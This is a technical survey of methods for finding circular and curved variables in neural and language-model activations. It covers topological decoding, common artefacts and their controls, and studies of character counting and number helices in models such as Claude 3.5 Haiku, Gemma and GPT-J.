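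One explanation is that the cells represent the mouse's own estimate of its heading, which may be wrong or may lead or lag the actual heading. The camera measurements may also contain errors. But the comparison somewhat favours the blind angle, because SPUD computes that angle from the same spikes the angle is then used to explain. A stricter test would decode the angle from some of the cells and use it to predict the others, which is how Jensen and colleagues compared candidate manifolds.

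Rybakken and colleagues reached a similar result by applying circular coordinates to recordings from the same experiment, including recordings of cells in a second brain region. They smoothed each cell's firing over time, kept six principal components, thinned the data to 100 points and used the longest-lasting loop to compute an angle for each point. They gave each remaining moment the angle of the nearest of these points. They then selected, without camera data, the cells whose firing clearly depended on the decoded angle, and repeated the analysis on those cells with less smoothing.

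One recording contained 90 periods, lasting two seconds on average, in which the decoded angle explained the neural activity clearly better than the measured head direction. The decoded angle was ahead of the measured one in some parts of the box and behind it in others. Random noise in the spikes would not produce this pattern. The surroundings may distort the mouse's sense of direction, but the pattern could also come from tracking errors or from cells that respond to something slightly different, such as gaze.

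Rybakken and colleagues also subtracted the activity that the decoded angle predicted and searched the remainder. They found no second loop, but one dimension of the remaining activity correlated with the mouse's running speed. Subtracting a known variable's contribution is a useful way to look for further variables without guessing what they are.

### Zero point, direction and meaning

The zero of a blind coordinate is arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every f leaves all the steps unchanged, and SPUD can start measuring anywhere on its curve. The direction of increase is also arbitrary. With clean data, two labelled states are enough to fix both, provided their values are neither the same nor exactly opposite. For a model's ring of months, labels for January and April would fix the expected positions of the other ten months, which the analyst could then check.

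Finding out what the coordinate means takes more work. Rybakken and colleagues point out that steady movement around the ring over time would suggest something periodic. Software from He and colleagues can plot decoded coordinates on a map of the space where the animal moved. For a language model, the equivalent would be to sort texts by their coordinate and read them in order.

### Separating two circular coordinates

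A torus has two loops, so it needs two circular coordinates. De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson computed both for 400 points on a torus, and the coordinates matched the true angles almost perfectly. Plotting one coordinate against the other is also a good check of the shape. On a torus, the coordinates vary independently and the points fill the square. On two separate rings, each coordinate stays nearly constant while the other varies, so the points form a cross.

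But the two coordinates can also come out mixed. If the true angles are x and y, then x and x + y are an equally valid pair, because subtracting x from x + y gives y. For the earlier prompts that combine months with hours of the day, the analysis might return the month angle and the sum of the month and hour angles.

*Toroidal Coordinates* (Scoccola, Gakhar and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to separate the coordinates. It defines a coordinate's energy as essentially the sum of its squared steps between neighbouring points. The overlap of two coordinates is the same sum with each squared step replaced by the product of the two coordinates' steps. Coordinates that vary independently have an overlap near zero.

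One of their examples uses photographs of two figurines, a dog and Yoda, on platforms that turn at different speeds. One coordinate followed the dog and had an energy of 3.07. The other mixed the two rotations and had an energy of 10.48, and the overlap was −3.08. Adding the dog's coordinate to the mixed one changes these values to

overlap: −3.08 + 3.07 = −0.01

energy: 10.48 + 3.07 − 2 × 3.08 = 7.39

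The new coordinate followed Yoda alone.

The multiples must be whole numbers, because half an angle would jump by half a turn after one trip around the ring. Several coordinates can be combined in many ways. Scoccola and colleagues search these combinations with lattice reduction, a technique from number theory that repeatedly adds multiples of one coordinate to another, or subtracts them, to lower the total energy. They tested it on simulated cells tuned to three angles of a bat's head. Lattice reduction recovered all three angles in every run, whereas computing the coordinates separately failed in many runs.

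Lattice reduction can't always remove the overlap. A grid-cell module's triangular lattice has three equally good axes, and any two form a valid pair that overlaps. The pair is still informative. In simulations, Kang and colleagues located each grid cell's firing field on the decoded torus, and the distances between these fields closely matched the distances between the cells' positions within a tile of the real lattice.

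Hermansen and colleagues used lattice reduction on real grid cells. They also extended the coordinates from the thinned set of points to every moment of the recording and to a different session. Extending them to another session tests whether they describe a lasting feature of the network or only one set of data. A transformer analyst could run the same test with a new set of prompts.

### Matching a loop to a known variable

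CIRCOL, a method from Grande and Meilă (2026), in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data*, helps identify what a loop represents. The analyst supplies a list of candidate variables, each of which gives every point an angle. For a single loop, let s be the step that the loop's own coordinate takes along a link, and c the candidate's step along the same link, taking the shorter way around. CIRCOL computes

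p = Σ w s c / Σ w s²

over all links, with weights w that correct for uneven data. The result is approximately the number of times the candidate goes around while the state goes around the loop once.

In the four-point example, every s is ¼ and the true heading also has steps of ¼, so p = 1. A candidate with steps of 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 gets p = 0 because it rises and falls back instead of going around the loop.

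Several candidates may pass this test, so CIRCOL also compares their energies. On a simulated circle, the true angle θ had p = 1, while 2θ and 3θ had p = 2 and p = 3 and about four and nine times the energy, so CIRCOL chose θ. When there are several loops, it chooses the set of candidates that accounts for every loop with the lowest total energy.

Grande and Meilă then tested CIRCOL on head-direction cells from a mouse. The measured head direction had a p close to 1, as expected. In a harder test, they removed head direction from the list of candidates and chose seven cells with preferred directions spread around the circle. Seven cells have 360 possible circular orders, if rotations and reversals count as the same order. They made one candidate from each order, and CIRCOL picked the correct one. The same test would suit a language model's loop of weekdays, since seven days also have 360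 possible orders.

CIRCOL can only choose from the variables on the list. It also needs a clear loop, and it may not distinguish between variables that cycle together. In ordinary text, the month and the position in the farming year would both have a p near 1. Prompts that vary one without the other would provide better evidence than a small difference in energy.

### Decoding transformer activations

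Most of these calculations use only the points, so they also work on activations. The steps that depend on time or on individual cells need replacements.

| Step | Use with activations |
|---|---|
| Compute angles from a loop | Unchanged once one variable dominates the point cloud |
| Fit a curve and find the nearest point | Unchanged, including for variables with two ends |
| Separate mixed coordinates | Unchanged |
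| Match a loop to candidate variables | Unchanged, with candidates taken from properties of the prompts |
| Smooth activity over time | No equivalent for separate prompts; averaging prompts with the same value needs labels |
| Keep the cells tuned to the decoded angle | Keep the directions in activation space that vary with it |
| Remove the angle and search again | Subtract the part of each activation that the angle predicts |

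A researcher who already knows the variable often doesn't need a blind method. For example, they can write prompts about each month, compute the centroid of each month's activations, join the 12 centroids in calendar order and find where a new activation falls on the curve. The month labels already give this coordinate a zero, a direction and a meaning.

Two linear probes can also recover the angle together, with one predicting its cosine and the other its sine. On the four-cell ring, cell A minus cell C equals 40 cos θ, and cell B minus cell D equals 40 sin θ. At a heading of 45°, both differences are about 28, which gives an angle of exactly 45°.

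Labels that play no part in finding the coordinate may still be useful as an independent test of it, as the camera was for the mice. A match between the labels and the coordinate is then stronger evidence than a good fit by a probe trained on the same kind of labels.

The blind methods are most useful when nobody knows which variable to label, as with the manifold for imprecise measurements in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They could also help when the available labels describe the world but the model's internal value may differ, as a mouse's sense of direction can differ from its actual heading.

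## When the methods show a false shape or miss a real one

A shape found without labels is informative only if the same analysis would not have produced it from ordinary data. Several standard methods produce waves, arches and loops from data that merely change smoothly, and some also fail to detect real rings.

### Waves from data that only drift

In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA can produce oscillating components even when nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording explain in a commentary, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), that this happens when the signals are smooth in time or space, or are copies of one brief signal shifted in time.

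The simplest example is a random walk, in which a point moves by a random amount in a random direction at each step. It has no rhythm, and in a space with many dimensions it keeps getting further from where it started. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to such a walk when the dimensions far outnumber the steps. After t of n steps, the coordinate along the k-th component is proportional to

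cos(πkt/n)

and that component holds 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three components therefore hold 61%, 15% and 7%. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely. The cause is much the same as for the ring, since the distance between two points depends only on how many steps separate them. A walk has two ends, so its waves come in half cycles.

| Share of the walk completed | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
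|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/6 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2/3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 5/6 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

With each component scaled to run from −1 to 1, a plot of the first two components of the walk shows an arch. A plot of the second and third shows a closed loop, because the walk passes through the point (0.5, 0) at both 1/6 and 5/6 of its length. Steps in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so two points m steps apart are about √m step lengths apart in the full space. In a walk of 1,000 steps, that puts about 26 step lengths between the two moments that coincide in the plot. A barcode computed from the second and third components alone would have a long loop bar, but one computed from the full distances would have none, because distance grows steadily with the number of steps between points,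 as it does on a line.

As a document's topic and style change, activations at successive tokens may drift in a similar way. Jumps between tokens should weaken the effect, but averaging over neighbouring tokens removes the jumps and keeps the drift. The waves can still appear if activations tend to return to an average value. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein added a pull towards a fixed point, the components were still waves, although a stronger pull spread the variance more evenly among them.

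Changing the length of the text can expose a phantom wave. The fourth component of a random walk completes two cycles whatever the length, so its period is 500 tokens over a 1,000-token text but 250 when only the first 500 tokens are analyzed. A real period would stay the same. Projecting a second document onto the components from the first should also make a phantom wave disappear, because independent walks drift in unrelated directions. A wave that survives might still represent only the token's position in the text, which the analyst can test by adding unrelated text at the start.

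Shifts in time can create a loop from a single signal, as *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* helps to show. Suppose every neuron carries the same bell-shaped signal z(t) at its own strength aᵢ. The population state then moves out along a straight line and back. But if the experimenters recorded the neurons in different sessions, each signal may come early or late by a small time τᵢ, which gives

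aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the rate at which z changes. The second term has its own pattern across neurons, so PCA finds a second component. While z rises, z′ is positive, and while z falls, z′ is negative, so the two components trace a loop when plotted against each other. A transformer avoids this particular problem because all the coordinates of an activation come from the same forward pass.

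Elsayed and Cunningham proposed a more general control in *Structure in neural population recordings: an expected byproduct of simpler phenomena?* (2017). Their method generates surrogate data that keep simple features of the recording, such as the correlations across times, neurons and experimental conditions, but are otherwise random. If the surrogates contain the same wave or loop as the recording, that shape is not evidence of anything beyond those features. This control matters most for methods that search for one particular shape, such as jPCA, which Dyer and Kording note looks for rotations and can find them in data that have none.

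### Arches from a single ordering

Some of the clearest arches come from voting records. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied 401 members of the 2005 US House of Representatives. For each pair of members, they computed d, the share of 669 votes on which the pair disagreed. They then replaced d with 1 − exp(−d), which grows more slowly at large distances, and applied multidimensional scaling, the step in Isomap that turns a table of distances into positions. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

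To explain the horseshoes, Diaconis and colleagues imagined the members of one party evenly spaced along a straight line, at positions x from 0 to 1. When long distances count for less than they should, the first two coordinates are approximately proportional to

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

The first coordinate, a sine, rises along nearly the whole line, peaks at x = 0.93 and then falls slightly. The second rises to the middle and falls again, which bends the line into a horseshoe whose ends curl inwards like those of a broken ring. The random walk bends for the same reason, because its distances grow only with the square root of the separation. Tables of similarities like this one always have a first component that can be taken to rise steadily and a second with a single peak, which may be why horseshoes are so common.

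The ordering along a horseshoe is real, but an analyst can mistake the second axis for a second variable, or the whole shape for a ring with a gap. For a language model's curve of years, an analyst can check for a ring by comparing the centroids of the earliest and latest years in the full activation space. These would be close together on a ring but among the most distant pairs of centroids on an arch.

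Even a real ordering may not measure what it appears to. The members' order broadly matched the liberal ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a campaign group. Yet two Republicans with the same rating of 15% ranked 248th and 373rd. Each had taken the liberal side in three of the 20 votes behind the rating, but never in the same vote. The coordinate measured how similarly people voted, which usually tracks how liberal they are but didn't for these two.

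### False rings and gaps in UMAP and t-SNE plots

The dispute over UMAP and t-SNE has been sharpest in single-cell genomics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and plot the cells in two dimensions. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that reducing thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data, and that the plots do more harm than good for exploring data.

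A two-dimensional plot cannot always preserve the distances between points. Suppose seven points are all equally far apart, as the vectors for seven unrelated words might be. In any two-dimensional plot of them, the largest distance will be at least twice the smallest. One arrangement that achieves this minimum places six points in a hexagon around the seventh, so even the least distorted plot of seven unordered points can look like a ring.

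In a reply, *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) accept that the plots don't preserve distances but argue that Chari and Pachter judged them by the wrong measures. The plots contain useful biological information when measured by whether neighbours stay neighbours and cells of one class stay together. Both sides can be right, but the distortions matter more when looking for a ring. A ring depends on how neighbourhoods connect over long distances, and a plot can preserve most neighbours while breaking a ring at one place or joining the ends of an open curve.

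Known errors in nonlinear embeddings include false paths and exaggerated differences between clusters, according to *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, which introduces software for displaying such distortions. An analyst can also check for them by redrawing the plot with different random seeds and numbers of neighbours, then measuring any apparent gap or connection in the original activations.

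### Rings hidden by noise

Persistent homology avoids plotting, but it can miss a ring that a plot shows clearly. In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (2023), Damrich, Berens and Kobak placed 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1 in a 50-dimensional space and added random noise along every axis. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, the bar representing the circle could not be distinguished from bars that arose by chance. UMAP and t-SNE showed a clear ring in the same data, which supports the case for such plots that Berens and Kobak later made with Lause.

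As with the earlier ring hidden by scatter along 1,000 axes, the noise makes all the distances similar. The balls around the points therefore all merge at about the same size, and the hole barely appears. In two dimensions, by contrast, a few stray points can land in the middle of the circle and fill the hole early. At this noise level, straight-line distances stopped working at around 30 dimensions, far fewer than the thousands in a residual stream.

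Damrich and colleagues recommend replacing straight-line distances with distances based on random walks through a network. They link each point to its nearest neighbours and imagine a walker who follows a randomly chosen link at every step. If H(i, j) is the average number of steps the walker takes to get from i to j, the effective resistance between the two points is

R(i, j) = (H(i, j) + H(j, i)) / V − 1/nᵢ − 1/nⱼ + 2aᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ)

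where nᵢ is the number of links at point i, V is the sum of these numbers over all points, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j share a link and 0 if they don't. The first term is the electrical resistance between the points if every link were a 1-ohm resistor. In a large network, that term depends almost entirely on nᵢ and nⱼ, so the other terms remove this effect.

The resistance between two points is low when many routes connect them. One stray link across the ring can shorten the path distances that Isomap uses, but a random walk seldom crosses it. When Damrich and colleagues added ten random links to the network for a noisy circle, the shortest paths changed drastically while the resistances stayed nearly the same.

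Each method's score was the gap between the longest bar and the next longest, as a share of the longest. For the circle in 50 dimensions, the score for straight-line distances reached zero at a noise level of about 0.2. Effective resistance did far better, as did diffusion distance, which compares where random walks from two starting points are likely to be after a fixed number of steps. Distances based on UMAP's neighbour strengths, which Gardner and colleagues used for grid cells, did only modestly better than straight-line distances. This weakness matters less for the grid-cell torus, because Gardner and colleagues had already reduced the data to six dimensions.

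The remedy works less well on a torus. With 1,000 points, effective resistance was no better than straight-line distance, and diffusion distance was worse. Both methods again beat straight-line distance when the torus was sampled more densely. The benchmark also used the best settings for each method on each data set, which an analyst with unknown data can't do, although the random-walk methods weren't very sensitive to their settings. On a sphere, used as a negative control, none of the methods found a lasting loop.

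Damrich and colleagues also tried the methods on six sets of gene-activity data with known cycles, such as the cycle of cell division. The random-walk distances again scored best. But with some of the other methods, the longest bar belonged to an implausible loop, which the researchers discovered only by looking at which cells formed it. For a language model, the equivalent check would be to list the prompts in order around the loop and see whether that order makes sense.

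### Oscillations and the grid-cell torus

Even the grid-cell torus depends on details of the analysis that have little to do with the animal's position. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) reanalyzed the recordings of Gardner and colleagues and scored each barcode from 0 to 1 by its similarity to an ideal torus's barcode. They then shifted every spike by a random amount of time. Small shifts made little difference, but the torus disappeared when the shifts exceeded a critical size, which ranged from 103 to 484 milliseconds depending on the module.

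Each cell's firing map kept its hexagonal pattern because the rat took four to five seconds to get from one firing field to the next. Regular single-cell maps therefore don't guarantee a detectable torus.

The critical shifts are similar in length to the cycles of two brain rhythms, at about four and eight cycles per second. To test whether the rhythms matter, di Sarra and colleagues simulated 75 grid cells that fired randomly at rates set by the rat's position. When a shared rhythm also raised and lowered the rates, the barcodes resembled the real ones. Without the rhythm, the barcodes were much less similar, and the void tended to appear only as the loops closed. The simulated cells had no connections, so a torus by itself is not evidence of an attractor network.

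di Sarra and colleagues conclude that oscillations play a crucial role in the torus. Their simulations give better support to a narrower claim, which is that oscillations make the torus easier to detect. Every simulated cell had a repeating map to begin with, and the torus disappeared when the researchers displaced the firing fields by more than about 10 to 15% of the grid spacing.

Part of the effect also comes from Gardner and colleagues keeping only the most active moments. When di Sarra and colleagues chose moments at random instead, the real data looked much less like a torus, while the simulation without oscillations looked more like one. Without a shared rhythm, the busiest moments are largely those when many cells happened to fire more than usual, so this filter selects noise. Transformer researchers who filter activations by size, or by how strongly a feature is active, should repeat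 the analysis on a random selection.

### Circles inherited from word statistics

An analyst studying a language model can apply the methods correctly, find a real circle and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) represented passages of Wikipedia as lists of 10,000 ones and zeros, each showing whether a particular common word was present. PCA on the 12 entries for the months gave a circle before the researchers had trained any network.

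They then trained a small network to compress each list to 1,000 numbers and reconstruct it. The vectors it learned for the months also formed a circle, although its task involved no calculation with dates. Overlap between vectors in superposition usually causes interference, but some of the overlap in this arrangement helps with reconstruction because it links words that occur together. The vector for December overlaps with the one for Christmas, so the presence of December counts as evidence for Christmas.

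The circle also depended on how much the network had to compress. With more dimensions available, the months' vectors became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared, while the Roman numerals still formed an ordered curve. Two models could therefore have the same abilities with months even if only one of them has a month circle.

Karkada and colleagues found that the months still formed a circle after they removed sentences that named several months from the training text. They also found that a handful of strongly seasonal words is enough to recover the order of the months, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" are not. Removing sentences that name several months therefore does not rule out a statistical origin for the circle.

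These results undermine the step from finding a circle to concluding that the model calculates with it. The activations still lie near the circle, and a probe can read the month from them.

For comparison, Prieto and colleagues trained two networks on tasks whose inputs had no such correlations. One network added numbers on a cycle. The other took two large US cities and predicted whether the first was north-west, north-east, south-west or south-east of the second. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so no pair was more common than another. The first network still learned circles, and the second learned a map. The researchers then measured accuracy after keeping only the dimensions that contained these shapes, or after removing them.

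| Network | Intact | Only the circles or map kept | Circles or map removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition on a cycle | 100% | 94% | 3% |
| Direction between cities | 98% | 93% | 22% |

Without the map, the second network did no better than guessing among four directions. These shapes come from the task, and the networks depend on them.

A model may also learn a circle from text and then use it. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models use such structure to add numbers and place line breaks. They also found that when the context makes clear that "May" is a month, the months' activations become more circular from layer to layer, which fixed word vectors can't explain.

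Researchers find out whether a model uses its circle by intervening on it. For example, they could ask a model which month comes five months after November and move the activation from November's place on the circle to January's. If the model uses that position in the calculation, its answer should change from April to June. Moving the activation the same distance in random directions shouldn't have this effect.

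### Controls for a transformer study

The controls below add to the null models for barcodes described earlier.

| Possible error | Control | Sign that the error has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Drift across tokens looks like a wave | Analyse half the text; project a new document onto the same components | The period halves, or the wave disappears |
| Simple correlations produce the shape | Generate random data with the same correlations across positions and coordinates | The random data contain the same shape |
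| An arch looks like a ring | Compare the two end values in the full activation space | The ends are far apart |
| UMAP or t-SNE creates a loop or gap | Change the seed and the number of neighbours; measure the original distances | The feature changes, or the distances don't match it |
| Noise hides a ring | Plant an artificial ring; repeat with effective resistance | The analysis misses the planted ring |
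| Filtering creates or hides the shape | Repeat with randomly chosen activations | The result depends on the filter |
| A long bar belongs to an irrelevant loop | List the prompts in order around the loop | The order makes no sense |
| The shape comes from word statistics | Run the same analysis on word counts or word embeddings | The same shape appears without a transformer |
| The model doesn't use the shape | Move activations along it during a calculation | The answer doesn't change as predicted |

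Researchers can test how small a ring their analysis can detect by adding an artificial one to the model's activations. They pick two random perpendicular directions in activation space and give each prompt a random angle θ. To each prompt's real activation, they add r cos θ along the first direction and r sin θ along the second, and then run the full analysis. By reducing r until the analysis fails, they learn the radius of the smallest ring it can detect among the model's other variables. If that radius is larger than that of any ring the model could plausibly contain, finding no ring is not evidence that there isn't one.

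## Character counts and numbers in language models

The number of characters written so far on a line is the most completely traced continuous variable in a commercial language model. Anthropic's October 2025 paper *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* explains how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes this count, what shape the count takes in the residual stream and how the model uses it to determine where lines end.

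### The line-breaking task

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a model receives only token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has. It has to count the characters on the current line, infer the width from earlier lines and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

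One test prompt has lines of at most 50 characters. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the correct prediction is a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46.

For the main analysis, the researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

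### Ten features and one curve

The researchers started from a dictionary of 10 million features, produced by a crosscoder, a close relative of the SAE. They averaged each feature's activation at every character count to get its tuning curve. Ten features had smooth curves that peaked at different counts. Neighbouring curves overlap, so two features are active for most counts, and the curves get wider as the count grows. Dictionaries of other sizes gave nearly the same curves, so the ten features are probably not an accident of one training run.

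The researchers then computed 150 centroids from the residual stream after layer 2, one for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components explain 95% of their variance. The centroids form a curve resembling a helix when plotted along the first three components. The ten features alone reproduce this curve closely, apart from slight kinks near each feature's direction.

An ordinary linear probe would not have revealed the curve, because after layer 1 it explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count, which looks like strong evidence for a single straight direction. Individual tokens represent the count less precisely than the centroids do. Classifiers trained to pick the exact count out of 150 possibilities were typically off by about five characters.

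### Why the curve ripples

A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart when storing 150 distinguishable counts. A straight line would work poorly because, with equal spacing, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1, and a transformer rescales its vectors to a standard length before each layer processes them. Giving every count its own axis would avoid this problem but take up 150 dimensions.

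The bending has a side effect that the researchers call ringing. As the gap between two counts grows, the similarity of their centroids falls below zero and then rises above it again. A circle shows why. Suppose each point on the circle should ideally resemble only its closest neighbours. Such a sharp peak needs many frequencies, for the same reason that narrow tuning curves do. If there is room for only five dimensions (a constant and two sine and cosine pairs, equally weighted), the similarity of two points separated by an angle θ is

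(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This is 1 at 0°, 0 at 72°, −0.25 at about 104°, 0 again at 144° and 0.2 at 180°. Haiku's curve has two ends and its tuning widens, so sines and cosines match it only approximately, but they explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components. An analyst who sees such ripples in a plot of centroids therefore doesn't need a second variable to explain them.

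### Attention heads that rotate one curve against another

Haiku stores the line width separately, at the tokens for line breaks, where its representation forms another curve. To estimate the remaining space, the model must compare the count at the current token with the width at an earlier one. Attention heads are suited to this comparison because each head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and every earlier token's vector by another, and the dot product of the two results determines how much attention the earlier token receives.

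*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* reports that the curves for character count and line width are only loosely aligned in the residual stream. The probe direction for a given count is most similar to the one for the same width, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After multiplication by the matrices of a "boundary head", the best matches have a similarity close to 1, and each count matches a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produces almost no alignment.

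The calculation is easiest to follow on a circle. Put count i at the angle iω and width k at the angle kω, and let the head rotate all the counts forward by εω. The dot product of the two positions is then

cos((k − i − ε)ω)

The score is largest when exactly ε characters remain on the line (k − i = ε). Only the difference between k and i matters, so one head works for every line width. On a single circle, the score would peak again after a full turn, but combining several frequencies suppresses the extra peaks. If count and width each lay along a single axis, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which grows as the line fills up and has no peak near the end.

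A single boundary head's output is ambiguous because it is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku adds the outputs of about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset. Each output varies almost along a straight line, but the sum traces a curve in two dimensions, with the different amounts of remaining space evenly spread along it.

### Deciding to break the line

About 90% of the way through the model, the centroids for the remaining space and those for the length of the next word lie in perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately. Adding one centroid from each set gives a point for each combination of remaining space and word length. A flat boundary separates the points where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

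The researchers took this boundary from the centroids and applied it to individual tokens in real data. It ranked a token that should precede a line break above one that shouldn't 91% of the time. Some errors arise because Haiku sometimes mispredicts the next word. The boundary can't be the whole mechanism, because many words consist of several tokens and the researchers did not work out how the model handles those.

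### How Haiku builds the count

The curve begins in the first layer, where five attention heads explain 93% of the variance in the count. Across the first two layers, 11 heads explain 97%. Each head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so a head that switches after four tokens initially contributes an estimate of about 16 characters. After the switch, it contributes a larger estimate, corrected for whether the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average.

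Different heads switch at different points. In the first layer, each head's contribution lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the contributions are added, so analyzing any one of these heads alone would miss the manifold. The sum is a rough estimate, which heads in the second layer refine.

### Tests by intervention

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers first removed the subspace containing it from one early layer. This greatly worsened predictions only when the next token was a line break. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same size.

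They then altered the model's internal count in the "aluminum" prompt without changing the text. They subtracted the centroid for the true count and added the centroid for another count at the last two tokens, in three neighbouring early layers. Doing this within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar substitution in the two-dimensional subspace that represents remaining space also changed the prediction.

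Another experiment built on the finding that some of the counting heads also attend to the symbols "@@". These symbols appear in records of changes to source code, where it can make sense to start counting from a point other than the line break. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew attention away from the line break and disrupted a prediction that originally had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive were mainly code symbols, and insertions that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is persuasive evidence for the mechanism because the researchers used it to find a new way to make the model fail.

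### The comparison with place cells

The researchers compare the ten features to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is at a particular place. They also liken the features for remaining space to boundary cells, which fire at particular distances from a wall. They see another parallel in the widening tuning curves, because brains also represent large numbers less precisely than small ones. They call these parallels suggestive but imperfect.

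The character-counting work also shares methods with neuroscience. It describes the representation mostly through tuning curves, PCA on centroids and decoders, and its removal of a subspace is the counterpart of a lesion. It didn't need persistent cohomology, nonlinear dimensionality reduction or a coordinate inferred without knowing the variable, because the true count for every token could be calculated from the text. Persistent cohomology wouldn't have recognised the variable either, because a character count has two ends and doesn't form a loop.

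The researchers knew how to calculate the label, but their first attempt, which used only probes and interventions, made little progress. They were training linear probes, hadn't separated the character count from the line width, and didn't expect the width to be stored only at the line breaks. They learned which quantities to measure, and where, from the dictionary features. Working out what to measure may be the hardest step, as well as the first, for variables less obvious than a character count.

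### A later spiral in Gemma

A similar curve exists in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at widths from 30 to 80 characters and averaged the model's activity at each character position. In the early layers, the averages formed roughly a line, with the later positions squeezed together. A smooth spiral appeared only at layers 18 to 22 of the 34, whereas Haiku's curve was already clear after layer 2.

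The spiral's subspace had its strongest effect on the model's predictions in layers 0 to 5, before the spiral was visible. Perhaps the cruder early curve already contains most of what the model needs to place a line break. Modell's release years showed a similar mismatch between the layer with the cleanest plot and the layer where the variable mattered most.

Gemma also has a closer parallel to place cells. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied features from a transcoder, a dictionary trained to imitate a feed-forward network. Seven of the eight layer 20 features with the cleanest peaks followed the tuning curve of a single neuron in that network. The match may be less common among features with less clean peaks. Across all layers, 142 features passed a looser test for a peak, and only 27 of them had weights that closely matched those of one neuron.

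### Numbers as a helix

Language models also represent the numbers they read along curves. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They proposed that the residual stream at the token for a number a is approximately

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

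where C is a matrix fitted to the activations. The first term is a straight line and each period T adds a circle. A line with one circle makes an ordinary helix, so the authors call this shape a generalised helix. On the four circles, 17 has the positions 1, 2, 7 and 17, which are its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The circle of period 100 alone could give all 100 numbers different positions, but 16 and 17 would be only 3.6° apart. On the circle of period 2, they are on opposite sides. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that the model has several circles because they add this precision, but leaves the question open.

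To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number's token with the helix's prediction for the right one. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the right answer. For comparison, they inserted the complete activation for the right number, its first nine principal components, or a polynomial fit with as many terms as the helix.

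| Task | Complete activation | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix preserves most of what the model uses. It does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation task, so the activations must contain something else that matters for those tasks. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order has no useful effect, which shows that the formula can't fit just any data.

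### Adding numbers by rotation

On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. With period 10, the number 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is 144° after removing a full turn. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. This method is the clock algorithm, which researchers had earlier proposed for modular addition.

In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. The feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the networks combine the angles. They also found that the sum's helix was less influential in Llama than in the other two models.

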